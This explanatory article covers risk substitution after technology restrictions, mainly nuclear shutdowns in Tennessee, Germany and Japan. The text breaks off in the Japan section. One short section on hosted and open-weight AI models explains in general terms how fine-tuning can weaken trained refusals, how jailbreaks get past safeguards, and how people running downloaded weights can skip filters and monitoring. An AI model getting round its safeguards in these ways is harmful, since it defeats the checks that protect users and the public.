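# Substitution toward riskier alternatives after technology restrictions, from nuclear power to AI

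## How a restriction can raise the risk it was meant to lower

Governments and companies restrict technologies to reduce harm, for example by closing plants, banning chemicals, redesigning drugs, blocking websites or withdrawing online services. But the people who relied on the technology usually still want what it gave them, and some turn to a substitute. If enough people switch and the substitute is harmful enough, the restriction raises total harm.

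After the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, began to inspect them more strictly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility that then ran the country's largest power system, shut down all five reactors at its two nuclear plants. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, found that coal plants on the same grid replaced the lost output about one for one. Roughly a quarter of the replacement came from the Paradise plant in Kentucky. Airborne particle concentrations rose in the surrounding county, and babies born there after the shutdown weighed about 134 grams less than expected from a comparison with other counties, against an earlier average of about 3,267 grams. The working paper later became an article in *Nature Energy*, which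 Science News covered in *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

The shutdown may still have done more good than harm, because a closed reactor is also much less likely to have an accident. Whether it did depends on how much activity moved to the substitute and how much worse the substitute was.

### How much displacement it takes

The displacement share, d, is the fraction of the lost activity that moves to a given substitute. The rest stops or goes elsewhere. The hazard ratio, r, is the expected harm per unit of use of the substitute, divided by the expected harm per unit of use of the restricted technology. (Medical statisticians use the same term for something else.)

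Suppose a restriction removes use that carried harm H. A share d of that use moves to the substitute, where each unit does r times as much harm as before, so the substitute adds d × r × H. Subtracting the harm that has gone away gives

net change in harm = H × (d × r − 1)

A negative result means that the restriction reduced harm on balance, and a positive one means that it backfired. The two effects cancel when d × r equals 1, so the break-even hazard ratio is 1/d. If 40 percent of users switch, d is 0.4, and the restriction backfires only if the substitute is more than 2.5 times as harmful. Suppose H is 100 units. If r is 2, the restriction removes 100 units of harm and the substitute adds 80, so harm falls by 20 units. If r is 5, the substitute adds 200 units, so harm doubles.

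When r is 2, the restriction still reduces total harm, but substitution offsets four fifths of its apparent benefit. Counting only the harm from the restricted technology would give a benefit of 100 rather than 20.

In the Tennessee Valley, d was close to 1, so the break-even ratio was too. Replacing nuclear power with coal would therefore do net harm even if coal was only somewhat more harmful per megawatt-hour.

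Often there are several substitutes. Then each gets its own d and r, and the formula becomes

net change in harm = H × (sum of d × r over all substitutes − 1)

If 30 percent of users move to something four times as harmful, 50 percent move to something a fifth as harmful, and the rest cause no further harm, total harm rises by 30 percent (1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3), even though most of those who switched are now safer. Electricity grids also replace a lost source with a mix of alternatives. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* simulated the US grid without nuclear power for a year and found that coal, gas and oil all made up the loss, each with its own emissions.

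The formula implies that, as long as people use no more of the substitutes than they used of the original, a restriction can backfire only if at least one substitute is riskier than the thing restricted. Anyone who claims a backfire must therefore name that substitute and give some reason to think r is above 1. This can be hard when the substitute is new or little studied. Whipple's early essay *Redistributing Risk* cites the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and may have been no safer.

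Both numbers depend on the unit of use. A megawatt-hour of coal power can replace a megawatt-hour of nuclear power, but a dose of one drug may not replace a dose of another, and people who switch may use more of the substitute than they did of the original. H includes only the harm from use that the restriction eliminates, so if half the users ignore a ban, H excludes the harm from their use.

### What the averages hide

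A single d and a single r treat all users alike, but users often differ, and a few of them cause most of the harm. In an invented case with 100 users, ninety casual users together cause 10 units of harm and ten heavy users cause 90. After a restriction, 20 percent of the casual users and 90 percent of the heavy users switch to a substitute twice as harmful, and the rest stop. Averaged across all 100 users, d is 0.27 and d × r is 0.54, so the restriction seems to have removed nearly half the harm. But harm from the casual users actually falls by 6 units while harm from the heavy users rises by 72, so total harm rises by 66. The calculation therefore has to sum over groups, each with its own H, d and r. Averaging can also make a restriction look worse than it is, if the most harmful users act on impulse and give up easily.

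The effects of a restriction can also change over time. Severnini compared the eighteen months before the TVA shutdown with the eighteen months after it, a window shorter than the two years it typically takes to build a coal plant. He chose this window to isolate how existing plants responded when the reactors stopped. His one-for-one figure therefore describes the short run, and a utility with ten years to adjust might build something cleaner or dirtier. *Types of risk transformation* (Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray, 2012) follows a group of flame retardants and describes risks changing from one kind to another as both the world and people's understanding of it changed. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) points out that a rule that passed its test when it was adopted can become less suitable as conditions change. He recommends scheduling reviews in advance and counting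 side effects as well as intended benefits in those reviews.

The hardest comparison is between a steady harm and a rare, large one. Coal smoke does damage every day that shows up in health statistics, while a reactor accident may not happen in a lifetime but could kill or displace a great many people. The two are usually compared by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size, but nobody can measure the probability of rare events well. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would kill 10,000 people and that a coal plant of the same output kills one person a year. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the reactor's expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year and r is 10. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is one death a year and r is 1. With complete displacement, closing the reactor is a serious mistake in the first case and makes no difference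 to expected deaths in the second.

The Tennessee shutdown may have prevented accidents. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at the Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review indicated that the reactors at the other plant, Sequoyah, could not shut down safely in an accident. Severnini measured how the extra coal affected birth weights but could not measure any accidents avoided, so birth weights alone do not give the shutdown's net effect.

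People also tend to notice one kind of harm more than the other. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the main book on these tradeoffs, Esty contrasts the passions raised by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the mild interest in burning coal, whose harm to air quality is well documented. This uneven attention is a reason to calculate both harms, but it does not prove that the fear of disasters is a mistake. Someone may reasonably think that 10,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over centuries, and calculating hazard ratios will not settle that disagreement.

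The formula counts only harms, so it leaves out the benefits people lose when they give up a restricted technology. Someone who takes up nothing in its place contributes zero to the added harm, yet may be much worse off. A low d makes a backfire less likely, but it also tends to leave more people without the service. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) makes a similar distinction using hospitals. A drug's side effects are a separate problem from the shortage of doctors' time, because they would occur even if treatment were free and unlimited. The new risks that a rule creates are likewise distinct from what the rule costs.

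The lost benefits of a restricted technology can be hard to distinguish from the harms of its substitute. In one of Wiener's examples, a ban on asbestos might prevent cancers but also lead to more road deaths by removing what was then an ideal lining for car brakes. An analyst can count those deaths as a lost benefit of asbestos or as harm from the replacement lining, but not as both.

### Graham and Wiener's four types

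The standard vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the one a policy aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the policy creates or increases. Graham and Wiener ask whether the two risks are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
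|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | Risk offset: fuel-efficient cars are cheaper to run, so their owners drive more and use up part of the fuel saved | Risk transfer: passenger airbags save adults in crashes and kill some children |
| **Different kind of risk** | Risk substitution: less chlorine in tap water lowers cancer risk and raises the risk of waterborne disease | Risk transformation: closing a reactor removes an accident risk near the reactor and adds air pollution near a coal plant |

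Their "risk substitution" is narrower than the ordinary idea of people switching to a substitute. A switch from one product to another can fall into any of the four categories, depending on who bears which risk.

The classification does not show how large each risk is. By 1997, according to federal figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is a clear net gain in lives, but also a transfer of risk that few parents would have accepted if it had been described to them that way. The classification does help predict which risks regulators will overlook. As Esty summarizes the book's argument, an agency can easily disregard a side effect that falls outside its mandate or on people with no voice in its decisions. The Tennessee case fits this argument, because the nuclear regulator was responsible for reactors and another agency was responsible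 for the air in a Kentucky coal county.

Graham and Wiener also looked for "risk-superior" moves, which lower several risks at once. For airbags, these were smarter deployment and a rule that children sit in the back. Many such moves work by lowering r in the formula. Severnini's theoretical model similarly implies that a nuclear shutdown need not worsen air pollution if strict emission limits already constrain the coal plants.

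Reading this literature as a general case against regulation would be a mistake, and its own writers warn against it. Whipple thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without any obvious shift in risk. Wiener was almost sure that three decades of US risk regulation had done more good than harm, and wrote that some claims of risk tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated". One way to exaggerate a tradeoff is to ignore the risks people would have faced anyway. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites get injured, but they would have faced some danger in other jobs too, so only the difference in risk counts against the cleanup.

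### Riskier behavior without a switch

Risk compensation is economists' better-known explanation for how safety rules can defeat themselves, and it differs from substitution. People keep using the same technology but take more risks with it because they feel better protected. They don't switch to an alternative, so there is no d to estimate.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of the safety features that the US government required in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists these as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windshields, dual braking systems, and padded instrument panels. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman's conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". By his account, fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and other people outside cars did.

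The evidence for a complete offset is weak. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a companion study, claimed only that the data were broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking by drivers. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that the original argument rested on trends in published death figures, and that other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used more detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. The federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile traveled and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists. Those collisions should have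 increased if protected drivers had become reckless enough to cancel the benefit. Drivers may still compensate a little, but that is a much more modest claim than the complete offset that made the effect famous.

A weak safety rule can also lead producers to invest less in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, uses a game-theoretic model to show how this can happen when firms that adapt a general AI model must meet a weak minimum safety standard. The AI model's original developer can invest less in safety because those firms have to make up the difference anyway. The finished product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule at all.

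### Estimating what would have happened

Measuring d or r after the fact requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the restriction. This counterfactual can never be observed. If coal output rises after a reactor closes, some of the rise might have happened anyway because of a hot summer or a growing economy. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley also had a severe drought, which cut the output of TVA's dams and gave TVA another reason to run its coal plants harder. Severnini therefore adjusted his estimates for temperature and rainfall.

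Researchers can simulate a counterfactual, as was done for the US grid, but the results then depend on the model's assumptions about which plants would run. They can also look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some people's access to something for reasons unrelated to those people's choices. The TVA shutdown is a fairly good example because safety problems and regulatory pressure closed the reactors, and neither was related to the health of pregnant women in distant coal counties.

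Comparing birth weights before and after a coal plant raises its output is not enough to isolate the plant's effect, because birth weights drift for many reasons. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose average birth weight fell by 120 grams near a plant that raised its output and by 20 grams near plants that did not. Subtracting the 20 grams, which represent changes common to both groups, leaves an estimated effect of 100 grams. Severnini applied the method to almost 56,000 births, using counties whose coal plants had barely changed their output as the comparison group.

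The method depends on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Severnini argues that this is plausible because every mother in his sample lived near a coal plant and eighteen months left little time for families to move away. But the group with the largest rise in output consists of one plant in one county, so anything else that lowered birth weight there after 1985 would look like an effect of coal. Near the Cumberland plant, where particle levels rose by a similar amount from a lower start, he found no significant effect on birth weight. He takes this as a sign that particles do harm only above a certain concentration. That may be right, but something else specific to Paradise could also explain the difference. By his own account, his estimate is at least twice as large as those in epidemiological studies.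 The finding that coal replaced nuclear power is more certain than the exact figure of 134 grams, since it comes from monthly output records for each plant.

### Hosted and open-weight AI models

The effect of restricting an AI model depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. The provider can monitor accounts, block some of them, change the model overnight or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall existing copies.

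This affects safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. The provider runs filters and account monitoring separately, and a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can also weaken the refusals, and Laufer and colleagues mention observations that this is a particular problem when the weights are open. Users of hosted models find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, but the provider can spot a jailbreak and patch it for everyone at once. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

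Restrictions can fall on open-weight models or hosted ones. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, and Nvidia organized an open letter against them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), a sharply critical commentary, reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days of the letter's release, while Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Such a limit would push some users toward hosted services and leave others with the copies they already have. A limit on hosted models would send some users to other hosted models with their own safeguards and some to open-weight models that nobody monitors, so d and r need separate estimates for each destination.

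## Germany's nuclear phase-out after 2011

Germany closed more nuclear capacity than the Tennessee Valley Authority did, over twelve years. Researchers can therefore study what replaced the reactors well beyond the first months, but each year makes it harder to know what would have happened if Germany had kept them.

In 2000, eleven years before the Fukushima accident, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power by limiting how much more electricity each plant could produce. By 2010 only two of the oldest reactors had shut, and late that year Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the remaining 17. This account comes from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for WePlanet, a campaign group that favors nuclear power, and the Anthropocene Institute, which helps to fund it.

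In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel's government ordered eight reactors shut down, at first for three months and then, from August, permanently. Two of them, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had already been idle since 2007 and 2009 respectively. The other nine were to close on a new timetable. One closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three closed on the last day of 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government let them run until April 15, 2023, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

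The 2011 closures make a good natural experiment because an accident in Japan prompted them and no one had expected them based on conditions in the German electricity market.

### Modeling a Germany that kept its reactors

The most detailed study of the effects is a working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). It first compares how much power each fuel supplied in the twelve months before and after March 15, 2011, at similar levels of demand, excluding demand met by renewables. After that date, nuclear plants produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less each hour, while hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 more and gas plants about 2 more. Plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, added about 1 when demand was low.

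This kind of comparison is reliable only close to the event. Between 2011 and 2015, coal became much cheaper and gas more expensive, while old plants closed and new ones opened. The comparison also used national totals, but the harm from pollution depends on which plant burns the fuel and how many people live near it.

The economists estimated each plant's output through 2017 using a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records of plant output, which exist only from 2015 onward. The model predicted what fraction of its capacity each plant would use in a given hour. Its inputs were electricity demand, the weather, the plant's running cost, the amount of cheaper capacity available elsewhere, and features such as fuel and location. The economists treated each border connection as another plant,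 so the model also predicted imports and exports.

They then ran the model twice for the years 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. In the second, the closed reactors kept operating at an average of 80 percent of capacity, and the economists subtracted that output from the demand left for other plants. With less demand to meet, some coal and gas plants ran less and Germany exported more. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

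The 80 percent figure was a cautious choice, since newer reactors often reach 90 to 95 percent. The capacity totals in the working paper match the whole German fleet minus Krümmel, so the economists apparently also made a less cautious assumption, that Brunsbüttel would have come back into service. At 80 percent of capacity, it would have produced a little over 5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about a tenth of the nuclear output they count as lost.

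On records held back from training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in plants' annual averages, compared with 37 and 63 percent for an ordinary linear regression. The model's predictions also tracked readings at nearby pollution monitors about as closely as actual output did. National totals look less accurate. In the run with the phase-out, lignite plants generate an average of 160 TWh a year, but their actual output was 131 TWh in 2010 and 138 TWh in 2017. Errors that affect both runs equally cancel out when one run is subtracted from the other, but other errors may not, and the method gives no conventional margins of error.

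### What replaced the lost output

From March 2011 to the end of 2017, the closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear output a year, or 38 percent of what the reactors would otherwise have produced. Jarvis and colleagues estimated what replaced this output and how many deaths the extra air pollution caused in Germany.

| Replacement | Added output (TWh a year) | Share of lost nuclear output | Added deaths a year |
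|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 54% | 905 |
| Net imports | 10.2 | 19% | Not estimated |
| Gas | 8.3 | 16% | 73 |
| Lignite | 6.1 | 11% | 155 |
| Oil | 0.4 | 1% | 9 |

The two kinds of coal therefore had a combined displacement share of about 65 percent. Lignite was the cheapest of these fuels to burn, so lignite plants probably had little room to increase their output. The table omits renewables because the main estimate assumes that the closures did not affect them.

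The term "net imports" is slightly misleading here because Germany was a net exporter of electricity in both runs. Its surplus was 17.2 TWh a year with the phase-out and 27.4 TWh without it, and power stations in neighboring countries had to make up the difference.

Gas accounted for only 16 percent of the replacement over the whole period, compared with perhaps 40 percent in the before-and-after comparison around March 2011, probably because coal and gas plants cost about the same to run in 2011 and coal then became cheaper. Fuel prices unrelated to nuclear policy thus made the average substitute dirtier.

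### From extra coal to extra deaths

To estimate the health effects, the economists first used each plant's efficiency to calculate how much more fuel it burned because of the phase-out. They then used an EU database of large combustion plants to calculate the resulting emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles. For the damage from those emissions, they relied mainly on estimates for about 400 of Europe's largest coal plants, and assigned each German plant the damage rate of the nearest location on that list. Half of the German plants were within 14 kilometers of a listed location. These damage estimates, one of the study's most important inputs, come from a 2018 report for Europe Beyond Coal, an alliance that campaigns to close coal plants.

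The result was 1,142 additional deaths a year, 15 percent more than Germany's fossil-fuel plants would have caused with the reactors running. Dividing by the 53.2 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear output gives about 21 deaths per terawatt-hour. The same figures imply about 32 deaths per terawatt-hour of added hard coal power and 9 for added gas power. The economists left out pollution from the foreign plants that made up for Germany's reduced exports, and including it would raise the overall average.

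They also made a second estimate that did not use reported emissions. They measured how pollution at the three monitors nearest each plant changed when the plant generated more electricity, then applied results from ESCAPE, a European project that followed more than 350,000 people. In that research, death rates were 7 percent higher where the concentration of fine particles was 5 micrograms per cubic meter higher. The phase-out raised the concentration near power plants by an average of 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter, which at that rate means about 0.4 percent more deaths among the people exposed.

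This method gave 493 deaths a year, or about 9 per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output. It counts only people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, about 7.5 percent of the population, although fine particles travel much farther. The economists prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts for how pollution spreads. That figure is more than twice the lower one, so they overstate the agreement when they call the two results "remarkably consistent." But both methods give hundreds of deaths a year, mostly from hard coal.

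To compare deaths with other costs, the working paper values each one at $7.9 million, a figure economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. At that value, deaths from the extra pollution cost $8.7 billion a year. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, which adds $1.8 billion at $50 a tonne, and electricity cost $1.6 billion more to produce. Illness added $0.2 billion, which was roughly offset by lower accident and waste costs. The total was $12.2 billion a year.

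### The published estimate

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, with a lower social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is well below the earlier $12 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The main findings were still that coal and net imports replaced most of the lost output and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost.

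The article's abstract does not explain the reduction, but the low end of its range almost certainly assumes fewer deaths, a lower value for each death, or both. That figure, roughly $3.5 billion, is less than half of what the working paper had attributed to deaths alone, so cutting the other costs could not have brought the total down that far.

The working paper had already tested changes of this kind. Replacing $7.9 million with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimate of $3 million reduced the total from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion, though the economists considered the OECD value far too low at the time. Using death estimates based on the pollution monitors instead would have given a total of about $8 billion. Both results fall within the published range.

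The figure of 1,100 deaths a year that commentators often quote comes from the working paper. The published cost comes from a different calculation, so it is misleading to present the two as one result.

### How large the accident risk would have to be

Jarvis and colleagues valued the avoided accident risk and nuclear waste together at $3 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power that Germany gave up, or about $0.2 billion a year. The published range is €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour.

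Under the working paper's assumptions, the phase-out would break even only if avoiding nuclear accidents and waste were worth about $230 per megawatt-hour, nearly 80 times the economists' figure of $3. When they raised that figure to $30, the benefit was still only about $2 billion a year. When they also used the OECD's low value for a death, the phase-out still cost Germany more than $4 billion a year. The lower published estimate of the cost, €3 billion a year, leaves a smaller margin. If the lost output was about the same, that estimate amounts to about €56 per megawatt-hour, still more than ten times the top of the published range for accidents and waste.

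Each megawatt-hour of lost nuclear power avoided $3 of harm but led to about $200 of pollution and climate damage from its replacements. In the net-harm formula, d × r is therefore about 67, far above the break-even value of 1.

The working paper assumes that without the phase-out the reactors would have closed by 2032 instead of 2022, so the policy reduced nuclear output for 21 years. At $12 billion a year, its total cost is about $250 billion. The Japan Center for Economic Research has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Even at the upper figure, the phase-out pays for itself only if Germany would otherwise have had at least a one-in-three chance of such an accident within those 21 years.

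The actual chance was probably much smaller. The economists cite Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years would be 0.4 to 1 percent. With the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the required chance falls from 33 percent to about 10 percent, which is still at least ten times the estimated chance.

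This comparison is fairer to opponents of nuclear power than a count of deaths, because a death toll leaves out cleanup, compensation and the loss of homes and land, which make up most of the damage from Fukushima. The comparison still relies on expected harm, however. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a sufficiently cautious policymaker could choose the phase-out anyway, though they think this would require extreme caution.

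They suspect that visibility explains more. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. After a reactor accident, everyone knows which plant was responsible, whereas air pollution slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, and nobody can trace a particular death to one smokestack.

### Would the coal have burned anyway?

Only an implausibly large accident risk would reverse the result, so most of the serious disagreement is about what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. If Germany would have burned nearly as much coal anyway, the phase-out did much less harm.

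Between 2010 and 2017, annual output from renewables rose by 97 TWh, while nuclear output fell by 64 TWh and hard coal output fell by about 10 TWh. Coal output could have fallen further if the reactors had kept running. German law guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price, which gave investors reason to build wind and solar farms whether or not the reactors stayed open, and the new renewable power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

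The phase-out may have caused some of the growth in renewable power, which should then count in its favor. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 TWh a year. When Jarvis and colleagues credited this entire increase to the phase-out, their estimate of its annual cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

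The effect is small partly because the extra renewables arrive gradually, reducing fossil-fuel generation by only about 5 TWh a year on average. A lasting 30 TWh a year would be more than half of the lost nuclear output. The test is therefore good evidence about the years up to 2017 but weaker evidence about later ones. Electricity models also cannot capture the possibility that Germany would have lost interest in subsidizing wind and solar power on such a scale if it had kept its reactors.

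The EU's emissions trading system raises a different objection, which concerns only carbon dioxide. Power plants in the EU need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU limits the supply of allowances. When German coal plants bought more, fewer were left for other companies, which had to emit less, then or later. If this offset were complete, the phase-out would have added nothing to European carbon emissions, and the working paper's estimate of $1.8 billion in climate damage would fall to zero. The offset is probably incomplete, because the EU has been taking surplus allowances off the market since 2019.

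The cap does not offset sulfur dioxide or particles in the air around a German coal plant. Some people near factories or power plants elsewhere in Europe may have breathed cleaner air because allowance prices rose, which would offset some of the deaths, but the German estimates do not count this effect. Excluding climate damage, the working paper's total is still more than $10 billion.

The third disagreement is about when the coal plants would have closed. According to two earlier studies that the economists cite, Germany would have needed 4 gigawatts less fossil-fuel capacity by 2020 and 8 gigawatts less by 2030 without the phase-out. If so, keeping the reactors would have led some coal and gas plants to close early or never open, and a model that treats the existing plants as fixed could underestimate the benefit. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues recount that Sigmar Gabriel, then the minister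 responsible for energy, made this connection in 2014, when he wrote to Sweden's prime minister that "we cannot simultaneously quit nuclear energy and coal-based power generation".

Supporters of nuclear power have taken this argument furthest. Ocean Energy Resources' *General* (2021), a trade-press item, describes a report from that year which claimed that keeping the last six reactors would have let Germany give up coal by 2028, ten years ahead of the government's plan, and saved a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The American Nuclear Society's *Germany could save 1 billion tons of CO2 by 2045, says study* notes that the environmentalist Mark Lynas wrote the foreword. Lynas later co-wrote the WePlanet report with three others. The forecast depends on what politicians would have done with the spare capacity, and coal mining regions had resisted closures for decades.

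The reactors' future was uncertain too. Merkel's extension was only a few months old when Fukushima happened, and another government could have reversed it. Without the extension, the agreement of 2000 would have closed reactors one by one as they used up their quotas. Compared with that plan, the 2011 decision brought closures forward by a limited number of years, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to Fukushima resulted from the earlier policy. Running the plants longer would also have required investing about €500 million in each reactor.

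### Why later death tolls differ

The highest death toll comes from the WePlanet report, in which Núñez-Mujica and colleagues attribute about 24,600 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out between 2011 and March 2026. Their method is much simpler than that of the machine-learning study. They counted any shortfall from 2010 nuclear output, about 133 terawatt-hours (TWh), in later years as lost output, which came to 1,086 TWh. They assumed that coal replaced 98 percent of the loss and gas 2 percent until 2023, and that gas has replaced a larger share since. They then multiplied the replacement coal power by 24.5 deaths per TWh and the gas power by 2.8, rates from a 2007 article in *The Lancet*.

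WePlanet's estimate works out at about 23 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output, close to the working paper's 21. The totals for 2011 to 2017 are also close, at about 7,500 deaths by WePlanet's method and about 7,800 by the working paper's rate of 1,142 a year from March 2011. This is partly a coincidence, because WePlanet counts less lost output in those years but assumes that coal power replaced a larger share of it.

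Most of the difference comes from the years after 2017. Nearly half of the lost output that WePlanet counts falls in 2022 or later, after most of the remaining reactors had closed, and each full year from 2024 on adds another 133 TWh. An earlier edition of WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* estimated nearly 20,000 deaths. The total will keep growing with each update as long as Germany burns coal or gas.

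The estimates for those later years depend on the most doubtful assumptions. They assume that all the reactors running in 2010 would have produced as much power in 2025 as in 2010, though several would have been about fifty years old by then. The method also ignores imports and exports, although Jarvis and colleagues found that trade made up for about a fifth of the lost nuclear output. It also ignores any renewable power that Germany built because of the phase-out.

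The report's death rate for coal is also a weak point, because it is a fixed figure from 2007 that does not account for how clean German plants are now. The report assumes that coal plants emit almost 3 kilograms of sulfur oxides per megawatt-hour, while the emissions in the working paper come to between 0.4 and 0.6 kilograms for German hard coal and lignite. The sulfur figure does not enter the death count directly, but it suggests that the report's standard factors describe much dirtier plants than Germany's.

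*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025), a preprint based on hourly generation data, estimated 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions. Two of its authors also contributed to the far higher WePlanet estimate a year later. At 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, 5,800 deaths correspond to about 240 TWh of coal power, roughly a quarter of the amount behind the WePlanet figure. The two estimates therefore seem to differ mainly in how much coal power they attribute to the phase-out.

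WePlanet's campaigners also compare their death toll for the phase-out with Chernobyl's. They claim the phase-out caused five or six times as many deaths, based on a World Health Organization figure of about 4,000 for Chernobyl, which they call the most pessimistic estimate. Other researchers, who counted small radiation doses across all of Europe, have estimated tens of thousands of Chernobyl deaths, which would eliminate that difference. However, Chernobyl is a poor guide to what an accident at a German reactor would have done, because it was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building.

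## Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and the United States

In Germany, coal replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and air pollution from that coal caused most of the harm. When Japan and two American power systems lost reactors, the replacement fuels and the resulting harms varied. Japan relied heavily on imported gas and oil, which raised household bills. The Tennessee Valley Authority burned more coal and kept its rates almost steady, so much of the harm fell on people living near the coal plants. In California, gas plants replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

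### Japan: higher bills and less heating

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were running, and within 14 months none were. Utilities restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, and the fossil-fuel share of electricity generation rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. Replacing the nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 percent of Japan's economic output.

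In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) argue that utilities passed the cost of imported fuel on to households, that people then heated their homes less, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

At the time, each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single company selling power to households, and it needed government permission to change its rates. Requests had to reflect its costs. Prices therefore rose because of what utilities paid for fuel and not because customers wanted more power, which makes the price rise a useful natural experiment. It also varied between regions:

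| Region | Nuclear share of output, 2010 | Change in coal share by 2014 (points) | Change in oil share (points) | Change in gas share (points) | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | +20 | +20 | +1 | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | +3 | +12 | +26 | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | +7 | −3 | +23 | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | −3 | −4 | +6 | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | −12 | −8 | +18 | 14% |

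Two other regions, Hokuriku and Shikoku, also lost a lot of nuclear power but replaced it mostly with coal, which was relatively cheap. Prices there rose less. A cheap, dirty substitute keeps household bills lower but pollutes the air more than a cleaner, more expensive one.

The economists used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for the 21 largest cities, home to 28 percent of the population. They first estimated how households responded to prices. A 10 percent price increase reduced electricity use by about 3 percent, with a two-month delay, probably because people learn what they are paying only when the bill arrives. The response was clearer in winter than in summer.

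Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. The economists estimated that each hour below freezing raised a city's death rate for the month by 0.028 percent compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C, so a full day below freezing raised it by about 0.67 percent. Most of the added deaths were from heart and circulatory disease. Hot weather had no measurable effect, which the economists attribute to nearly 90 percent of homes having air conditioning.

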